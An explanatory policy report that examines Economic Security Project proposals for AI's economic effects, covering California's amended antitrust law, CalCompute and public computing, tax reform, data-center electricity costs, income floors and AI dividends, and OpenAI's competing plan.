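According to *California Redefines “Monopolization”* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, prosecutors will have to prove that a company has "substantial market power," which the law does not define, and that its conduct had an anticompetitive purpose or effect. If the company offers a justification, prosecutors will have to show that it could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way. Morrison Foerster expects prosecutors to take an interest in self-preferencing and restricted interoperability.

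Only the attorney general and district attorneys can sue under the bill. It originally let injured people and businesses sue as well, but the Senate Appropriations Committee removed that right on August 13, according to *Proposed Broad California Antitrust Legislation Moves Toward Full Senate Vote* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026). Other amendments deleted limits on the use of federal precedents and a rule that would have stopped companies from excusing harm in one market with benefits in another. *California to get more power to sue big businesses under anti-monopoly bill* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that the Chamber of Commerce had made weakening the bill its top priority and had spent at least $1 million on advertisements against it. After the changes, the Chamber took the bill off its list of main targets.

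The amendments divided the bill's supporters. The American Economic Liberties Project, which had worked on it for nearly four years, changed its position to "oppose unless amended." It noted that private plaintiffs have historically brought around 90% of federal antitrust cases, and that the federal government had not brought a major monopolization case for almost 25 years before it sued Google in 2020. Olle continued to support the bill. In Economic Security California Action's *California Senate Votes to End a Century of Monopoly Impunity* (2026), she said the Chamber had wrongly bet that "stripping one enforcement mechanism" would kill the bill. CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026) called the result a hollow victory for some of the bill's biggest proponents.

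The American Economic Liberties Project is right that the lost right to sue matters a great deal, but its charge that the law is a "rollback" looks too strong. It fears that the law will weaken suits under California's Unfair Competition Law, but the final text exempts cases brought on other grounds from the new limits. Olle called the final bill California's strongest tool against monopoly abuse in more than a century, which is hard to judge before anyone has used it. The attorney general could already bring federal monopolization cases, so the main gain is a state law under which judges are freer to depart from federal precedent.

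The COMPETE Act could also apply to employers' power over pay, because it explicitly protects competition for workers. But low pay alone does not break the law. If AI gives thousands of ordinary employers slightly more power over pay, few of them will have enough market power to support a case.

Unlike the BASED Act, the new law can apply to the cloud company. Prosecutors would have to show that the company has substantial market power even though it shares the market with two large rivals, and then answer any justification it gives, such as a shortage of chips. The developer could not bring the case itself, so it would have to persuade a prosecutor to act or sue in federal court under the older, narrower rules.

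## Public computing, taxes and cash payments

Competition law can stop a cloud company from mistreating the developers that depend on it, but it does not give them another supplier. Government could offer one through a public option, a good or service that it provides, authorizes or procures for all, alongside private ones. ESP also wants to tax more of the gains from AI and pay some of them out as cash.

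### Public computing

Chao gives two examples, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) and CalCompute. NAIRR is a federal program that works with private partners to supply computing power, datasets and training. US researchers and educators apply, and NAIRR decides who gets access. CalCompute would be a public cloud in California for research that benefits the public and for people who cannot otherwise get enough computing. Its eligibility rules are not yet settled.

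In the earlier example, a cloud company spent 60 cents on computing and charged an AI developer $1 for it. If a public cloud had the same costs and charged only 60 cents, the developer would make 30 cents on each batch of questions instead of losing 10. The private cloud company might also cut its price to keep other customers. But the public cloud would need enough capacity for businesses as well as researchers, because a program for academics alone may be good for science but puts little pressure on private prices.

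Public spending does even less to reduce dependence on these firms if it only pays to rent their capacity. The government pays the $1, the researcher gets the computing, and the cloud company keeps its 40 cents and its control over supply. NAIRR runs this risk wherever its private partners provide the computing. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the law behind CalCompute, addresses this risk by calling for a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" with its own staff, preferably inside the University of California. The state would still depend on chipmakers such as Nvidia.

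### CalCompute is still a plan

Chao overstates CalCompute's status by describing it as a public option that SB 53 established in 2025. The law provides for a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute and report to the legislature by January 1, 2027 on its cost, funding, governance and users. The consortium then dissolves. Even these provisions take effect only when the legislature appropriates money for them.

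California left CalCompute out of its budget in May 2026, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). The California State Budget's *General Government and Statewide Issues* lists $1 million to expand Poppy, an AI assistant the state built for its employees, but nothing for CalCompute. An independent group then formed its own consortium with the approval of the state's Government Operations Agency. It includes researchers from seven California universities and expects to finish a report by January 1. This consortium is separate from the one in the law. The UC CalCompute Coalition, a group campaigning for the project, says the one in the law cannot exist until the legislature funds it.

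In November 2026, the agency recommended a publicly owned and operated CalCompute, partly so that independent researchers could test advanced AI systems. According to StateScoop, it also suggested a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organizations. Meanwhile, California is buying from the industry. In June it negotiated half-price access to Anthropic's Claude for state agencies. Echelman (2026) reports in *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* that some of the state's colleges are building data centers and their own alternatives to ChatGPT, though they still work with commercial providers.

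CalCompute first appeared in SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill that Economic Security California Action co-sponsored and Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety protocols, undergo annual audits and report incidents within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Newsom called it too stringent, according to *California Takes Another Crack at Regulating AI*. ESP's California arm then sponsored SB 53 with Encode Justice and Secure AI Project. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, and developers must report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers, but it does not require audits.

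### Taxing machines and labor

Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo found in 2020 that the US tax code favors investing in robots and software over employing people. Chao cites their warning that this may lead to too much automation.

If a clerk costs an employer $100 a day and software that does the same work costs $90, the employer will buy the software. But payroll taxes make up roughly 15% of the cost of employing someone, so without them the clerk would cost about $85 and keep the job. The tax leads the employer to choose software even though it costs more than the clerk does before tax. Tax reform could therefore prevent some automation that competition policy cannot.

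The 15% figure comes from Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, which also gives the main drawback of abolishing payroll taxes. These taxes fund Social Security and Medicare, and people support those programs partly because workers feel they have earned the benefits.

Chao mentions corporate taxes and a wealth tax as options, without proposing rates, and suggests using the revenue to support jobs in health care, childcare and the trades. Dynan and colleagues show how much the choice of taxes could matter. In the most disruptive of their four scenarios, the economy is about 35% larger after 30 years than it would otherwise have been, the number of workers is 6% lower, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. Federal debt is lower than currently projected by 49% of GDP.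 If those households received the extra income as a mix of wages and returns on capital, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP. The difference arises because the economists assume a tax rate of 15% on the new capital income, compared with an average of 25.9% for the richest fifth.

Higher taxes on capital would reduce saving and investment, and some capital would move abroad. A federal wealth tax might also be unconstitutional. Dynan and colleagues do not recommend one solution or say how likely each scenario is, so their results better support preparing for a large shift toward capital than adopting any particular tax.

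### Who pays for data centers' electricity

ESP argues that households are paying for the power plants and lines that data centers need. Chao notes that residential electricity prices rose 10% between 2022 and 2024 while commercial prices rose 3%, even though data centers' consumption was growing far faster than households'.

For example, if a utility spends $90 million a year on its grid and sells 900 million kilowatt-hours, each customer pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour toward the grid. A data center then adds 100 million kilowatt-hours of demand, which requires $30 million a year in new equipment. If the utility spreads the total cost evenly, everyone pays 12 cents, so the existing customers subsidize the data center. If the grid had enough spare capacity to need no new equipment, the rate would instead fall to 9 cents for everyone.

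Chao acknowledges in a footnote that household prices can fall where data centers use spare capacity or run outside peak hours. This caveat deserves more prominence. "Commercial users" also include shops and offices, so the gap between 10% and 3% does not show how data centers affected anyone's bill. The forecasts also vary a lot. Chao cites an estimate that families served by PJM, a large regional grid operator, will pay about $70 more a month, but also a Carnegie Mellon study that forecasts increases of up to 25% in some regional markets, or about $36 on the typical 2024 monthly bill of $142.

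Chao suggests making data centers disclose their energy use, putting them in a separate customer class and charging heavy users higher rates. In the example, a separate class would let the utility charge the data center the $30 million and keep everyone else's rate at 10 cents. Chao also suggests taxing very large users to pay for heat pumps and rooftop solar nearby. The first measures are easier to defend because they make data centers pay for costs they cause, whereas the tax could also fall on a data center that lowers its neighbors' bills.

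### An income floor and an AI dividend

In the April 2026 brief, Chao proposes an income floor, a minimum income secured by cash payments, for workers who lose their jobs to AI. This is much narrower than a universal basic income. Chao sets the condition that nobody should use the cash to justify replacing workers, or as a substitute for giving those workers a say in how employers adopt AI, but does not explain how to enforce it. One possibility is to charge employers more when they lay off more people, as US unemployment insurance already does.

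An AI dividend would be a regular payment to the public from the proceeds of AI. Chao says it is modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil and gas royalties and pays residents from the returns. Supporters also describe the dividend as compensation for the data that companies use to train models. That is a reason to pay people, but it does not determine how much they should receive or who should pay. No royalty on AI exists yet to finance such a fund.

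The United States has about 267 million adults, so paying each of them $1,000 a year would cost $267 billion. A fund that pays out 4% of its value each year would need about $6.7 trillion to cover that.

| Payment | Recipients | Yearly cost | Fund needed at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to every adult | 267 million | $267 billion | $6.7 trillion |
| $15,000 to workers likely to struggle | 6.1 million | $92 billion | $2.3 trillion |
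| $15,000 to everyone | 340 million | $5.1 trillion | $128 trillion |

The second row uses a Brookings Institution estimate, cited by Chao, of how many clerical and administrative workers are highly exposed to AI and would struggle to find new jobs. The third row uses the payment Dynan and colleagues chose to illustrate a basic income, an amount slightly below the poverty line for a single person.

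Nvidia, the company that has gained most visibly from AI, made a profit of $65.3 billion in one quarter, or about $261 billion a year at that rate. If the government took all of it, it still could not quite pay each adult $1,000 a year. If it instead put $261 billion into a fund every year and earned 4%, the fund would take about 18 years to reach $6.7 trillion. A dividend that people would notice therefore needs a much broader source of money than a few companies' profits, at least at their present size.

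Dynan and colleagues suggest that the government could start buying a modest number of shares now, or pass a law that triggers purchases if capital's share of income rises above a set level. Waiting would make it easier to fit the policy to the problem, but by then the owners of capital might be powerful enough to block the policy.

### Jobs or cash

Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama on economic policy, rejects both basic income and Alaska-style dividends. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, he argues that equal payments ignore the value of work, give money to people who do not need it and do too little for the people AI hurts most. He would spend the money on jobs that help others, such as caring for disabled people or counseling students, along with wage support, child payments and training. At his figure of $75,000 per job, the $267 billion cost of a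 $1,000 dividend would pay for about 3.6 million jobs.

This is a good argument against the dividend, because $1,000 would do little for someone who has lost a $50,000 salary. It is weaker against ESP's income floor, which goes to displaced workers. Chao also wants public money to support care jobs, but a laid-off bookkeeper may need cash for months before becoming a care worker, and may not want to become one.

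A fellow at the Economic Security Project argues in a memo that a worker with an income floor can leave an exploitative job or hold out for better pay. The fellow cites a review of 13 cash pilots in which employment rose. But participants were looking for work in an ordinary economy, and the results may not carry over to one where AI has removed many of the jobs.

The memo also acknowledges that Americans prefer new jobs to direct cash by more than three to one as a response to job losses from AI. The margin was much smaller in a survey that Dynan and colleagues cite, which asked people to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. In that survey, 39% chose a public jobs program and 31% chose a universal payment. Support for cash may depend on whether people think there will be jobs to go back to.

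### Cash and power

Cash payments do not change who owns the machines or sets the prices. A dividend of $1,000 a year is about $83 a month. If a landlord used pricing software to charge $70 a month more, the average increase that Chao attributes to RealPage, the tenant would have about $13 of the monthly dividend left. This supports Foster's view that social policy and market policy belong together.

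An income floor also gives workers bargaining power only if employers need them. A translator whose clients have all switched to software can't bargain by turning down bad jobs, because those clients no longer offer any work. If many people ended up in that position, they would depend on a payment that a future Congress could cut.

Public ownership might last longer than a tax. Dynan and colleagues point out that a narrow majority can change a tax rate, while selling off the public's shares would face more political and legal obstacles. But a passive fund gives the public income without much influence over companies, and an active fund would have influence that officials could misuse.

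Sharing monopoly profits is also in tension with competing them away. If the government took an additional half of Nvidia's profit and paid it out, each adult would get about $490 a year. If rival chipmakers then cut the profit in half, the payment would fall to about $245. The lost profit would go to Nvidia's customers through lower prices, and would reach the public only if those customers passed it on. Voters who receive the payment, and a government that has to fund it, might become less keen on antitrust cases.

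ESP does not discuss this problem, but there is a reasonable answer to it. A general tax on capital income, or a fund that owns shares across the economy, would lose less when one dominant company loses its position, because some of that company's customers would earn more. Until competition arrives, taxing monopoly profits is also less harmful than taxing most investment, because a company already charging its most profitable price has little reason to change it when the government takes a share of the profit.

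### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI published its own plan in April 2026, and much of it resembles ESP's. It proposed a public wealth fund, taxes on returns from AI and on automated labor, and a four-day workweek, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. Chao also discusses an AI dividend, taxes on capital and a four-day week, but wants competition rules for companies that supply AI as well. Neither Axios nor POLITICO's *Who Will Benefit From the AI Boom?* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed anything comparable to those rules. A wealth fund would give the public a share in AI companies' growth without making it easier for anyone to compete with them.

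Olle doubted that OpenAI was trying to turn its ideas into law. "We have not so far seen OpenAI do the kinds of things" it was suggesting, she told POLITICO. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, did not name any legislation it might support. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to a political group that had run ads against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who got a law like SB 53 passed.

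OpenAI's foundation later committed $250 million to help workers and communities cope with disruption and to test ways of sharing AI's gains, Axios reports. That is a substantial sum for experiments, but less than $1 per American adult. It also doesn't address Olle's question, which was about legislation.
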